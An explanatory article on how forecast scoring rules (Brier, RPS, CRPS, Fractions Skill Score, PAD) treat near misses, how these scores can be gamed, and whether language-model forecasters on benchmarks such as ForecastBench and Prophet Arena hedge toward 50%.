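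| Forecast (event in August) | Multi-category Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of July | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain of January | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| Equal chances for all twelve months | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| One third each on June, July and August | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Both scores are strictly proper, but one ranks certainty in July above knowing nothing and the other ranks it below. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* points out that all strictly proper scores give the true probabilities the best expected score but can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The RPS is a *distance-sensitive score*, while the multi-category Brier score ignores which wrong months received the probability. The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, depends only on the probability given to August.

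The credit for closeness is limited. A confident forecast that is two months off has an RPS of 2.00, which is worse than the score for equal chances. The comparison also depends on when the event happens, because equal chances score better when it falls near the middle of the year. If the event had come in January, equal chances would have scored 3.51, and even a confident forecast that was three months off would have beaten them.

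The forecast of one third on each of three months does best on both scores, and luck isn't the only reason. If those three months really are equally likely, its expected RPS is 0.44, compared with 0.67 for certainty in July. Giving credit for near misses therefore doesn't reward an uncertain forecaster for claiming certainty.

### A ladder of deadlines

The RPS is the sum of twelve Brier scores, one for each yes/no question "Will it happen by the end of month *k*?" It is strictly proper because forecasters get the best expected score on each question only by reporting the probability they believe, and the twelve answers together determine the probability of each month.

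A set of questions with successive deadlines therefore gives credit for closeness even under the ordinary Brier score, unlike the single question "In which month will it happen?" The difference is largest for someone who predicts that nothing will happen. Suppose the event happens in August and the organizers ask twelve separate questions of the form "Will it happen in July?" A forecaster who is certain of July gets 2 penalty points, one for the false alarm in July and one for the miss in August. A forecaster who answers "no" to all twelve gets only 1, so the near miss is penalized more than predicting no event, which is the double penalty in its original form. If the questions instead ask whether the event will happen by the end of each month, the first forecaster gets 1 point and the second gets 5, because the event has happened by the August deadline and the four after it.

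The spacing of the deadlines determines how much credit a near miss receives. If the only deadlines are the ends of the four quarters, a forecast that puts 100% on July would receive a perfect score when the event came in August, since both months are in the same quarter, while one that puts 100% on June would receive a full-point penalty if the event came in July.

### Distance in millimeters, not kilometers

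Rainfall and temperature can take any value, so there is no fixed list of months or categories. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the RPS by considering every possible threshold ("at most 1 mm?", "at most 1.1 mm?" and so on) and integrating the Brier scores over all of them. The result is in the units of the forecast quantity. For a single value with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error. It can also be written as

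CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|

where *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first part is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second part gives credit for spread, without which forecasters would do best to report a single value. The same formula works for the months. If the forecast is one third each on June, July and August, its draws are on average 1 month from August and 8/9 of a month from each other, so the score is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56 as before.

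The CRPS gives credit for a forecast that is close to the observed value, such as 9 mm when 10 mm fell. But when meteorologists compute it cell by cell, it ignores distance on the map, so a forecast that puts the 10 mm in the next cell gets no credit for being close.

*A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) demonstrates the consequence with artificial weather along a line of 101 points. The observed event is a smooth bump that rises 20 units above a background of 50. Most of the forecasts give a range of values at every point, with a standard deviation of 10. Some have the bump in the right place, some have it shifted along the line, and one has no bump. Others have no bump but show extra uncertainty in one region, to indicate that something unusual might happen there.

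| Forecast | Squared error of the forecast mean | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the right place | 0.19 | 2.34 |
| Extra uncertainty in the right place | 65.07 | 4.27 |
| No event | 65.07 | 4.48 |
| Extra uncertainty, 25 points away | 65.07 | 4.92 |
| Event 25 points away | 109.52 | 5.96 |
| Event 50 points away | 135.01 | 6.78 |

In squared error, forecasting the event 50 points away scores about twice as badly as forecasting no event, which is the double penalty. The CRPS narrows the gap, but the displaced event still scores worse. A displaced event starts to score worse than no event when it is about 15 points away. Skok and Pic found roughly the same threshold for the *energy score*, which extends the CRPS to the whole line at once, so scoring all the points together does not solve the problem. Beyond some distance all three scores level off, and moving the event further away adds little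 to the penalty.

These forecasts give a range of sizes for the event but only one position, so they are confident near misses in the sense described above, even though they consist of probabilities. An ensemble whose members put the storm in different places would, on average, do better than a forecast of no event under a strictly proper score, if the spread of positions matched the real uncertainty. The dataset contains no forecast of that kind, but its results do show that adding probabilities helps only if they cover what the forecaster is unsure about. To also give credit for closeness on the map, a score has to use more than a single cell, as neighborhood scores do.

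### Should accuracy reward closeness to the truth?

Philosophers have debated the same choice in more general terms. In *epistemic utility theory*, they try to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of having accurate beliefs, and they measure accuracy with proper scores. Theories of *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, rank false answers by how close they are to the truth. Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that the two approaches cannot be combined.

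Oddie's example is a forecast of whether tomorrow in Boulder, Colorado, will be hot and whether it will be rainy. Suppose it turns out hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" seems closer to the truth than "cool and dry" because it gets one thing wrong instead of two. But the four possible kinds of weather can be combined into fifteen statements, including odd ones such as "it will be hot if and only if it is rainy", and each of the two forecasts gets exactly eight of them wrong. Oddie's count refutes an earlier defense of ordinary accuracy scores, which held that people with nearly correct theories believe more truths in total. A score can credit closeness only if it gives some statements more weight than others.

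Weights do put forecasts that are certain of one answer in the right order. If only "hot?" and "rainy?" count, the Brier total is 1 for certainty in "hot and dry" and 2 for certainty in "cool and dry". The conflict comes from a principle that Oddie calls Weak Proximity. Under this principle, a person must never become less accurate when all their probability moves to the answer closest to the truth among those they consider possible.

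Proper scores violate Weak Proximity. In the twelve-month example, suppose the event comes in August and a forecaster gave July and September a 50% chance each. Both months are one month off, so by Weak Proximity, certainty in July would be at least as accurate. But the RPS gives the even split a penalty of 0.50 and certainty in July a penalty of 1.00. Under Oddie's assumptions, every proper score must penalize an error of 50% less than half as much as an error of 100%, so two half-errors together receive a smaller penalty than one complete error. Oddie proves that no reasonable choice of weights removes the conflict.

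Two replies accept the proof but reject the principle. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn, 2019) recommends a class of weighted scores and also uses closeness to the truth to defend the Brier score against a separate objection. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) argues that one can value closeness to the truth and other things too. The forecaster who split the probability between July and September was as close to the truth as the one who was certain of July, but was less committed to any single falsehood, and a proper score rewards that. Schoenfield considers it sensible to require only that the closer forecast score better *when all else is equal*.

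Schoenfield proves that proper scores can meet this requirement if they give equal weight to all statements of the form "at most *m*" and no weight to any others. When the outcomes are months, these statements are the ladder of deadlines, and scoring them by squared error gives the RPS. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that the probabilities of two months, both on the same side of the true month, are swapped. The forecast with more probability on the closer month scores better.

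The guarantee can fail when the swapped months are on opposite sides of the true one. With the probabilities Schoenfield uses, suppose a forecaster gives June 91%, July 1%, September 3% and October 5%, and the event comes in August. The RPS is 1.68. Swapping the figures for July and October moves probability closer to August, but the RPS rises to 1.75. The swap raises the forecaster's probability that the event would come by the end of July from 92% to 96%. Because the score squares errors, increasing this large error adds more to the score than reducing the small ones takes away.

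Replacing the squares with absolute differences would remove this anomaly, but the score would no longer be proper. Schoenfield gives the example of a person whose evidence supports a 90% chance that there are eight planets and a 10% chance that there is only one. On the absolute score, this person would expect to do better by moving the 10% from one planet to seven, against the evidence, because seven is closer to eight. The move would also improve the RPS if there are eight planets, but it would make the expected RPS worse, 0.69 against 0.63, because of the larger penalty if there is only one.

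This is a strong argument for Schoenfield's side when the goal is to score forecasters. Oddie's principle may be a reasonable ideal for judging how close someone's beliefs came to the truth. But forecasters who know how they are scored will respond to it, and a score that always favored the closer forecast could reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Philosophers still disagree, and *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) again defends combining truthlikeness with the Brier score.

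The choice of questions also matters. Schoenfield shows that asking about every possible window of time, such as "between March and May?", distorts the distances between dates, because the middle of the range belongs to more windows than the ends do. Asking about deadlines avoids this distortion. A year contains 78 windows of one or more consecutive months. If the event came in January, a forecaster who was certain of July would be wrong about 42 of them, while one certain of December would be wrong about only 22, the same number as for March.

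Whether closeness in time matters depends on how the forecast is used. Schoenfield imagines a host who is expecting about fifteen guests. For the number of chairs, fourteen is a better guess than thirteen. For a game played in pairs, thirteen is better than fourteen, because what matters is whether the number is odd or even. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, likewise concludes that once some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, the right way to score probabilities depends heavily on context. If a flood forecast for July comes in August, the forecast still serves a town well if it had to finish a flood wall before the water arrived, but it doesn't help a company that hired rescue boats for July alone.

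## How do neighborhood scores credit a near miss, and can they be gamed?

Neighborhood scores compare forecast and outcome over a window of cells, so a storm forecast slightly out of place can count as partly right. The most widely used is the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean published in 2008. Developers of AI weather models still use it. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026), for example, includes it among its measures to counteract the double penalty.

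### From marked cells to a score

To calculate the FSS, one chooses a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain, and marks every cell that exceeds it on the forecast map and on the observed map. One then centers a square window on each cell in turn and finds the fraction of cells in the window that have marks. This produces a map of forecast fractions, *F*, and a map of observed fractions, *O*. The score is

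FSS = 1 − Σ(*F* − *O*)² / (Σ*F*² + Σ*O*²)

where the sums run over all cells. The divisor is the largest value that the sum of squared differences could take, which it reaches when the two maps of fractions do not overlap anywhere. The FSS is then 0. It is 1 when the fractions agree everywhere.

Roberts and Lean illustrate the idea with a window of 5 by 5 cells. It rained in the central cell, but the forecast left that cell dry. The observed and forecast maps each have rain in 6 of the 25 cells, so the fractions match and the forecast counts as correct for that window.

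Skok and Kosovelj (2024) note in *Smoothing and Spatial Verification of Global Fields* that calculating the fractions is mathematically the same as blurring the marked maps. The FSS therefore blurs the forecast and observations by the same amount before comparing them, so a slightly displaced forecast still overlaps the observations. The window also slides across the map one cell at a time, so a near miss can't fall on the wrong side of a fixed boundary, as it could with quarterly deadlines.

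In a row of nine cells, rain falls in the fifth, and the forecast puts it in the sixth. With a window of one cell, each fraction is 1 where there is rain and 0 elsewhere. The observed and forecast rain do not overlap, so the FSS is 0. With a window of three cells, the observed fraction is 1/3 in cells 4, 5 and 6, and the forecast fraction is 1/3 in cells 5, 6 and 7. The two differ only in cells 4 and 7, so the squared differences add up to 2/9. The divisor is 6/9, and the FSS is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. With a window of five cells, the FSS is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

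For a narrow feature displaced by *d* cells and a window *n* cells wide, the general rule is

FSS = 1 − *d*/*n*

as long as *n* is larger than *d*. If the window is no wider than the displacement, the score is 0. The rule assumes that the edges of the map are far enough away not to matter.

Other forecasts for the same nine cells compare as follows:

| Forecast (rain observed in cell 5) | One-cell window | Three-cell window | Five-cell window |
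|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in cell 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Rain in cell 7 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Rain in cells 4, 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Rain everywhere | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forecasting rain everywhere beats the near miss with a one-cell window. The near miss scores far better when the window is three cells wide, and it also narrowly beats the vaguer forecast of rain in three cells. A forecast of no rain scores 0 with any window, so it never beats a displaced storm. The drizzle that did so well under squared error also scores 0 if it falls below the threshold, because no cells then count as rainy.

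The FSS also depends on whether one counts the cells above a threshold or those below it, as Lledó and colleagues point out. In the example, each map has eight dry cells, and seven of them are dry on both maps. If one counts the dry cells, the near miss scores 0.88 even with a one-cell window.

### How wide should the window be?

With a wider window, a forecast can score well despite larger position errors. When the window is wide enough to cover the whole map from any cell, position no longer matters and the score depends only on the frequency bias. A forecast with the right number of rain cells then scores 1 wherever they are, while one with twice the right number scores 0.8 and one with ten times the right number scores 0.2.

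Roberts and Lean therefore look for the smallest window at which a forecast becomes useful. By their convention, a forecast is useful when its FSS reaches 0.5 + *f*/2, where *f* is the fraction of the map on which the event occurred. This threshold is about 0.5 for a rare event. By the rule above, the FSS for a displaced feature reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement, so a forecast that puts a rain band 10 km out of place becomes useful with a 20 km window.

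The FSS passes 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement, which is also the width at which the double penalty stops putting a near miss behind a forecast of no rain. In the nine-cell example, the squared differences for a one-cell window add up to 2 for the near miss and 1 for no rain. For a three-cell window they add up to 2/9 and 3/9, so the near miss is ahead even before the division that gives the FSS.

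Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, object to using this level as a general test of skill. Roberts and Lean describe it as the score of a forecast that gives the fraction *f* everywhere, but the formula takes the squared differences from that uniform forecast and the divisor from a random yes/no forecast. If an event covers 10% of the map, the conventional level is 0.55, but a forecast of 10% everywhere would score only 0.18 with a one-cell window.

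Antonio and Aitchison propose comparing a forecast with one that scatters the right number of rain cells at random. With a window *n* cells wide, the random forecast has an expected score of about

FSS = 2*f*² / [2*f*² + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*² + *s*²]

where *s* is the standard deviation of the observed fractions. In a wide window, random scatter is almost uniform, and it can score very well. If the observed fractions vary with a standard deviation of half their mean, a random forecast scores close to 0.89 without containing any information about location.

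Antonio and Aitchison tried both standards on ECMWF rain forecasts for equatorial East Africa. The forecast for March 15, 2019 reached the conventional level for useful skill with a window about 2,000 km wide. At that scale, the forecast and observed fractions had a clearly negative correlation, so the forecast tended to have more rain where less fell. It beat random scatter only in windows narrower than about 200 km. The forecast for March 1 beat random scatter at every scale, even cell by cell, but it fell short of the conventional level in windows narrower than about 100 km. Antonio and Aitchison chose these cases to illustrate interesting behavior, so the cases don't show how often the two standards disagree. They still consider the conventional level suitable for estimating how far out of place a forecast is.

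### What the score reveals about real forecasts

Roberts and Lean used the FSS to test whether finer grids improve rain forecasts. They ran the Met Office's model with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km for ten summer days with showers or thunderstorms in 2003 and 2004, and compared the results with radar. The 1 km version was the most skillful except in windows narrower than about 10 to 15 km. It reached the useful level in windows about 40 to 70 km wide, 10 to 20 km narrower than the 12 km version needed. The gain was largest for heavy, localized rain, although such rain is harder to predict. The 4 km version improved little on the 12 km one, because models represent convection poorly at that spacing.

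ECMWF has tested the score on its own global forecasts. Lledó and colleagues compared daily rainfall forecasts for Europe, on a 9 km grid, with satellite-based estimates for December and June 2019. They used windows up to about 200 km wide, four rain thresholds and lead times of up to ten days. Skill increased with window size, and much of the gain came from first widening the window from one cell to 3 by 3 cells. This suggests that many errors were small displacements.

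Widening the window helped only up to a point. For rain above 1 mm, the December forecasts scored above 0.5 at nearly all scales and lead times, but the June forecasts fell below 0.5 after eight or nine days, even in windows of 100 to 200 km. For rain above 20 mm, the forecasts had some skill in December at short lead times and large scales, but little in June. In a similar test of cloudiness, based on the sunlight reaching the ground, the forecasts had little skill beyond seven or eight days at any scale, so by then they were wrong about more than the exact location.

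Lledó and colleagues caution that the 0.5 limit is strictly valid only if forecasts and observations have no overall bias, but here they did. Some forecasts that fell below the limit may still have been useful.

They also compared experimental two-day-ahead forecasts on 9 km and 4.5 km grids for storm Ciara, which affected western Europe in February 2020. They turned the forecasts into simulated satellite images of cloud and compared these with the real image in two regions.

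In a region of cold air with small, scattered clouds, the two forecasts scored about equally badly cell by cell, below 0.5. In wider windows, the 4.5 km forecast was better, and at two of the three thresholds it became useful in a window of 5 by 5 cells. In the region with the storm's main front, the 9 km forecast was better at every scale. The 4.5 km model had made the front too wide, and only a very large window could compensate for an error that large.

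In this storm, the FSS credited the finer model for scattered clouds in roughly the right places but penalized it for a front of the wrong shape. The score therefore does not automatically favor detail, though one storm cannot show which grid is better in general.

### A reward for forecasting rain too often

In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) asks whether a forecast can get a better neighborhood score by becoming less realistic. The analysis uses four numbers. The frequency bias *b* is 1 when the forecast has the right number of marked cells. As in the earlier analysis of squared error, σ is the variability of the forecast relative to the observations and ρ is their correlation, but both are now calculated from the window fractions. *C* is the standard deviation of the observed fractions divided by their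 mean. It is larger for rarer events and smaller windows. For an event that covers 10% of the map, *C* is 3 with a one-cell window.

In these terms, the score is

FSS = 2(*b* + σρ*C*²) / [1 + *b*² + *C*²(1 + σ²)]

If the other three numbers stay fixed, the frequency bias with the highest score is

*b* = √[1 + *C*²(1 + σ²) + σ²ρ²*C*⁴] − σρ*C*²

The bias that maximizes the FSS is 1 for a perfect forecast but usually higher for an imperfect one. Suppose the forecast varies as much as the observations (σ = 1), and *C* is also 1. With a correlation of 0.5, forecasting rain 30% too often gives the highest score, but this raises the FSS only from 0.75 to 0.77. With no correlation, forecasting rain 73% too often gives the highest score, raising it from 0.50 to 0.58. Antonio finds that gains of more than 0.05 occur when the correlation is below 0.5, and that gains are largest for windows of intermediate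 size.

The incentive to overforecast also appears when a storm is certain to hit exactly one of three neighboring cells. With a one-cell window, marking only the middle cell gives an expected FSS of 0.33, and marking all three gives 0.50. With a three-cell window, marking only the middle cell gives 0.78, and marking all three gives 0.58. Credit for near misses removes the reward for overforecasting here, because a single mark gets some credit whichever cell the storm hits.

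Squared error creates the opposite incentive, since it ranks a forecast of no storm above one with a single mark. An extra mark adds to the squared differences if it is wrong, but the incentives differ because it also adds to the sum that the FSS divides them by.

To remove this incentive, Antonio recommends percentile thresholds, which Roberts and Lean had already used. These mark the wettest 5% of cells on each map, rather than every cell with more than 4 mm of rain. Both maps then have the same number of marked cells, so forecasting more rain everywhere does not add any.

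With percentile thresholds, a model that forecasts half the real rainfall in exactly the right pattern would get a perfect score, so its rain amounts need a separate check. The treatment of the map's edges also affects the score. Roberts and Lean count everything outside the map as dry, which can bring back a difference between the average forecast and observed fractions. Antonio and Aitchison avoid this by mirroring the map beyond its edges.

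Some events simply happen or do not, and have no amounts to rank. For these, Antonio recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score (BDnSS), which Stein and Stoop introduced in 2024. It uses the same squared differences between window fractions, but divides them by the error of a separate reference forecast, such as one based on the average climate:

BDnSS = 1 − Σ(*F* − *O*)² / Σ(*R* − *O*)²

Here *R* is the fraction in the reference forecast. Adding marks to the forecast does not change the divisor, so the best frequency bias is always 1.

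### A reward for too little variation

A forecast that scatters its rain cells evenly over the map, instead of grouping them into storms, has window fractions that vary too little, even if its rain frequency is right. Neither score fully removes the incentive to scatter rain this way.

For the BDnSS, the best variability is σ = ρ, exactly as for ordinary squared error. For the FSS with *b* = 1, it is

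σ = {√[1 + ρ²*C*²(2 + *C*²)] − 1} / (ρ*C*²)

which usually lies between ρ and 1. It approaches 1 when *C* is large and ρ when *C* is small. Widening the window, which is how the FSS gives credit for near misses, therefore also brings it closer to squared error. In very wide windows this matters less, because any forecast with the right frequency scores close to 1.

The two formulas give these results for a correlation of 0.5:

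| Score | Best variability σ | Score at σ = 1 | Score at best σ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSS, *C* = 1 | 0.65 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.024 |
| FSS, *C* = 2 | 0.82 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
| BDnSS | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The BDnSS figures assume a reference forecast that has the right frequency and variability but no correlation with the observations. Antonio puts the gain from smoothing at about 0.01 or less for the FSS and about 0.1 for the BDnSS. When *C* is 1, the formula gives a slightly larger gain for the FSS than Antonio does, but smoothing still raises the BDnSS several times as much.

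A gain of 0.024 is not trivial, however. When *C* is 1, a completely flat forecast with the right frequency has an FSS of 0.67, only 0.08 below the realistic forecast. It follows from Antonio's formula that a forecast with realistic variability beats a flat one if

ρ > 1/(2 + *C*²)

The correlation has to exceed 0.5 under squared error, but under the FSS it has to exceed only 0.33 when *C* is 1 and 0.09 when *C* is 3. So the FSS reduces the double penalty most for rare events and small windows, and hardly at all when *C* is close to zero.

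Antonio's analysis is theoretical and changes one kind of error at a time, but in real forecasts, frequency, variability and correlation often change together. With a one-cell window, for example, the number of marked cells determines the variance, so *b* and σ cannot vary separately. Some combinations in the analysis are therefore impossible, and a few produce a negative FSS. The formulas show the direction of the incentive each score gives a forecaster, but not how much a working weather model could gain.

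Antonio also suggests scores that judge frequency, variability and correlation in separate terms. One of them, the Symmetric Bounded Efficiency, is

SBE = 1 − √{(1 − ρ)² + [(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)]² + [(1 − σ)/(1 + σ)]²}

When the correlation is 0.5 and the frequency is right, a forecast with realistic variability scores 0.50, and one with half that variability scores 0.40. Smoothing no longer improves the score, for much the same reason that it doesn't help under the adjusted loss Subich and colleagues used to sharpen GraphCast. Antonio notes that such scores may be harder to interpret and that meteorologists have little experience with them. These scores would also penalize a map of honestly reported averages, which should vary less than the weather.

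### Measuring how far the rain is out of place

One can measure the displacement itself instead of choosing a window. *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts* (Skok and Lledó, 2024) does this with the *precipitation attribution distance* (PAD), which matches forecast rain to observed rain.

The procedure first matches any rain the two maps have in the same place. It then picks a random wet point on one map and finds the nearest wet point on the other. If the first has 5 mm left and the second has 3 mm, it matches 3 mm, records the distance between the points, and subtracts 3 mm from both. It repeats this, alternating between the maps, until no more rain can be matched. The PAD is the average distance, weighted by the amount of rain matched at each step. It closely approximates the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the forecast rain would have to move to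 match the observed rain.

In the nine-cell example, the PAD is 1 cell for rain in the next cell and 4 cells for rain at the end of the row. A three-cell FSS is 0 whether the rain is three or four cells away.

Skok and Lledó applied the PAD to seven years of ECMWF's global rain forecasts, from 2016 to 2023. The average distance rose from about 180 km one day ahead to about 700 km nine days ahead, while the RMSE changed much less. They lacked good global observations, so they compared the forecasts with ECMWF's own forecasts for the first hours of each run. This probably makes the distances too small, because both sets share the model's biases.

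The PAD is not enough on its own. A forecast of no rain, for example, has nothing to match, so it has no distance, and all the observed rain remains unmatched. Skok and Lledó therefore also report the amount of unmatched rain. They don't match rain more than 3,000 km apart, because a storm over Europe is unrelated to one in the tropics. This limit is partly a matter of judgment, and it affects the result. For one nine-day forecast, the PAD was 786 km without the limit and 585 km with it.

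The PAD can be gamed too. In a test on a single case, Skok and Lledó lowered it by multiplying all the forecast amounts by a constant, or by adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere. Both methods left more rain unmatched, so anyone who also checked the amount of unmatched rain would notice. Smoothing the forecast helped less than it does under RMSE. It generally increased the PAD when the forecast was an exact but displaced copy of the observed event, and tended to do so for real forecasts at short lead times. At longer lead times the effect was mixed, and smoothing sometimes lowered the PAD a little.

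The PAD compares two single maps. The Wasserstein distance can also compare probabilities with an outcome, but it then equals the first term of the CRPS without the term that credits spread, so it is not proper. For the storm that is equally likely to hit any of three cells, an honest forecast has an expected distance of 0.89 cells, while forecasting the middle cell with certainty gives 0.67, a better score.

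### Proper scores for whole neighborhoods

The FSS is not proper for probability forecasts either. Suppose every cell has a 25% chance of rain and the forecaster cannot tell the cells apart. Over many cells, with a one-cell window, an honest forecast of 25% everywhere has an FSS of 0.40, while a forecast of 50% everywhere has an FSS of 0.50. This again happens because the divisor depends on the forecast.

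*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* shows how to give credit over a neighborhood and keep the score proper. The method reduces the forecast and the outcome to the same summary, such as the average rainfall in a group of cells or the fraction of them above a threshold, and then applies a proper score to the summary. This works because an honest forecast for every cell implies an honest forecast for any summary of them. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, so the method can combine several summaries and scales.

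For the fractions, the score is the squared difference between the expected and observed fractions, summed over all groups. This sum is the numerator in the FSS formula. When each group contains a single cell, it is the Brier score.

The three-cell storm shows how a combination can work. Each cell has its own yes/no question, as before. A further question asks whether the storm will hit the region that consists of the three cells. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

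| Forecast | Three cells | Region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the middle cell | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| No storm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One storm, equally likely in each cell | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The confident forecast now beats the forecast of no storm because it gets credit for the right region. The honest forecast still scores best, so the extra question about the region does not reward false confidence. Asking about the region is like adding a later deadline to a set of questions about when something will happen.

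The region score alone would not be enough, because it gives the confident forecast and the honest one the same mark. More generally, a score for a group of cells ignores errors that cancel out within the group. If only the average rainfall counts, a forecast can put far too much rain in one cell and none in the others and still get a perfect score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* recommends using such scores alongside others for this reason.

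The paper also tests the method on artificial weather on a 20-by-20 grid. Some forecasts had random errors at each point, either in the mean or in the spread. The ordinary CRPS penalized these errors heavily, while a CRPS for the average over a group of cells penalized them less as the groups grew. The errors were independent between points, so they tended to cancel out in the average. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates fine-grained noise, but it doesn't show that the method tolerates a misplaced storm.

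A forecast also gets credit for a near miss only if the storm hits the region it predicted. If the forecast is certain of a storm in one region and the storm hits the next, it is wrong about two cells and two regions and scores 4, while a forecast of no storm is wrong about one of each and scores 2. The double penalty therefore still applies to misses that cross into another region. Adding questions about larger regions can give credit for some of these misses, but someone has to decide how large the regions should be and how much weight each should carry.

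## Do language models that forecast hedge because of how they are scored?

Most tests of language models as forecasters ask for probabilities and grade them with the Brier score, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. But some researchers complain that the models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the evidence supports 85%. If the Brier score caused this hedging, probability scoring would have a fault much like that of squared error, which rewards blurred weather maps.

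In these complaints, "hedging" mostly means giving probabilities too close to 50%, rather than misreporting one's beliefs, which is the strict sense of the word. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that a model is too cautious, but not whether the probabilities it reports differ from its own estimates.

### Yes/no questions and the latest standings

A typical question asks whether an event will happen by a given date, and the forecaster answers with a probability. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

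*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a test that takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains a separate yes/no question for each team, so a forecaster who is certain of the wrong team incurs the double penalty, once on that team's question and once on the winner's.

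All the models in Prophet Arena receive the same news and the current market prices. On 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market prices had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Newer models have done less well without seeing the prices. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on events from March to June 2026, and all of them did worse than the market.

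ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that are still undecided. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from databases of statistics such as share prices, according to the research group Epoch AI. Since March 2026, the benchmark's main score has been the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect forecasts earn 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the new scale doesn't change the rankings.

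In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Market prices remain hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price they were shown, and none reliably beat it.

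The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between bots and paid professionals. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

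### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

When scores are this close, a small correction for caution can change who comes out ahead. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system with such a correction, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news and make independent forecasts. Another copy looks up facts on which they disagree and settles on a single probability *p*. The last step, called Platt scaling, moves *p* away from 50%:

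*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ]

The system uses *a* = √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier research on combining forecasts. This turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 95% into 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged. If a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the correction usually makes it worse.

On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the correction lowered the Brier score by about 6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, although the final difference is not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of questions instead, the score improved only to 0.1104.

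The gain suggests that the combined forecasts were too cautious, but not that only language models have this problem. The superforecasters' predictions also improved when Alur and colleagues pushed them away from 50%. The best value of *a* was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster.

A combined forecast can be too cautious even if each forecaster is honest. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find a different, independent clue that triples the odds, so each forecasts 75%. Someone with both clues would put the odds at nine to one, or 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is 75%. The superforecasters' score comes from the median forecast of a group, which can be too cautious for the same reason.

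The questions in this test had already been answered, so the researchers limited the news searches to earlier dates. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leaks of later information as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on such tests. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. Leaks could make the correction look more useful than it is, because moving a forecast toward 0% or 100% works best when the forecast is already on the correct side of 50%.

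Alur and colleagues also give two extracts from the model's reasoning as examples of hedging. In the first, the model forecast a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month, based on the index having risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but 60% looks like honest uncertainty. In the second, the model estimated a 98% chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknowns. This is closer to hedging in the strict sense, because the model reported a different number from the one it had reached, though the change is very small.

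### Caution compared with what?

Yang and colleagues also found models cautious, but they judged this against market prices. Across 100 events, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to the questions that turned out to be "yes". Llama 4 Scout was the most cautious and rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did.

Looking only at the "yes" outcomes makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the market gives each of 100 questions a 90% chance of "yes", a model gives each 80%, and 80 of the answers are "yes". On those 80 questions, the model's forecasts look too low. But over all 100, its forecasts match the share of "yes" answers exactly, while the market is overconfident. The model's Brier score is 0.16, slightly better than the market's 0.17.

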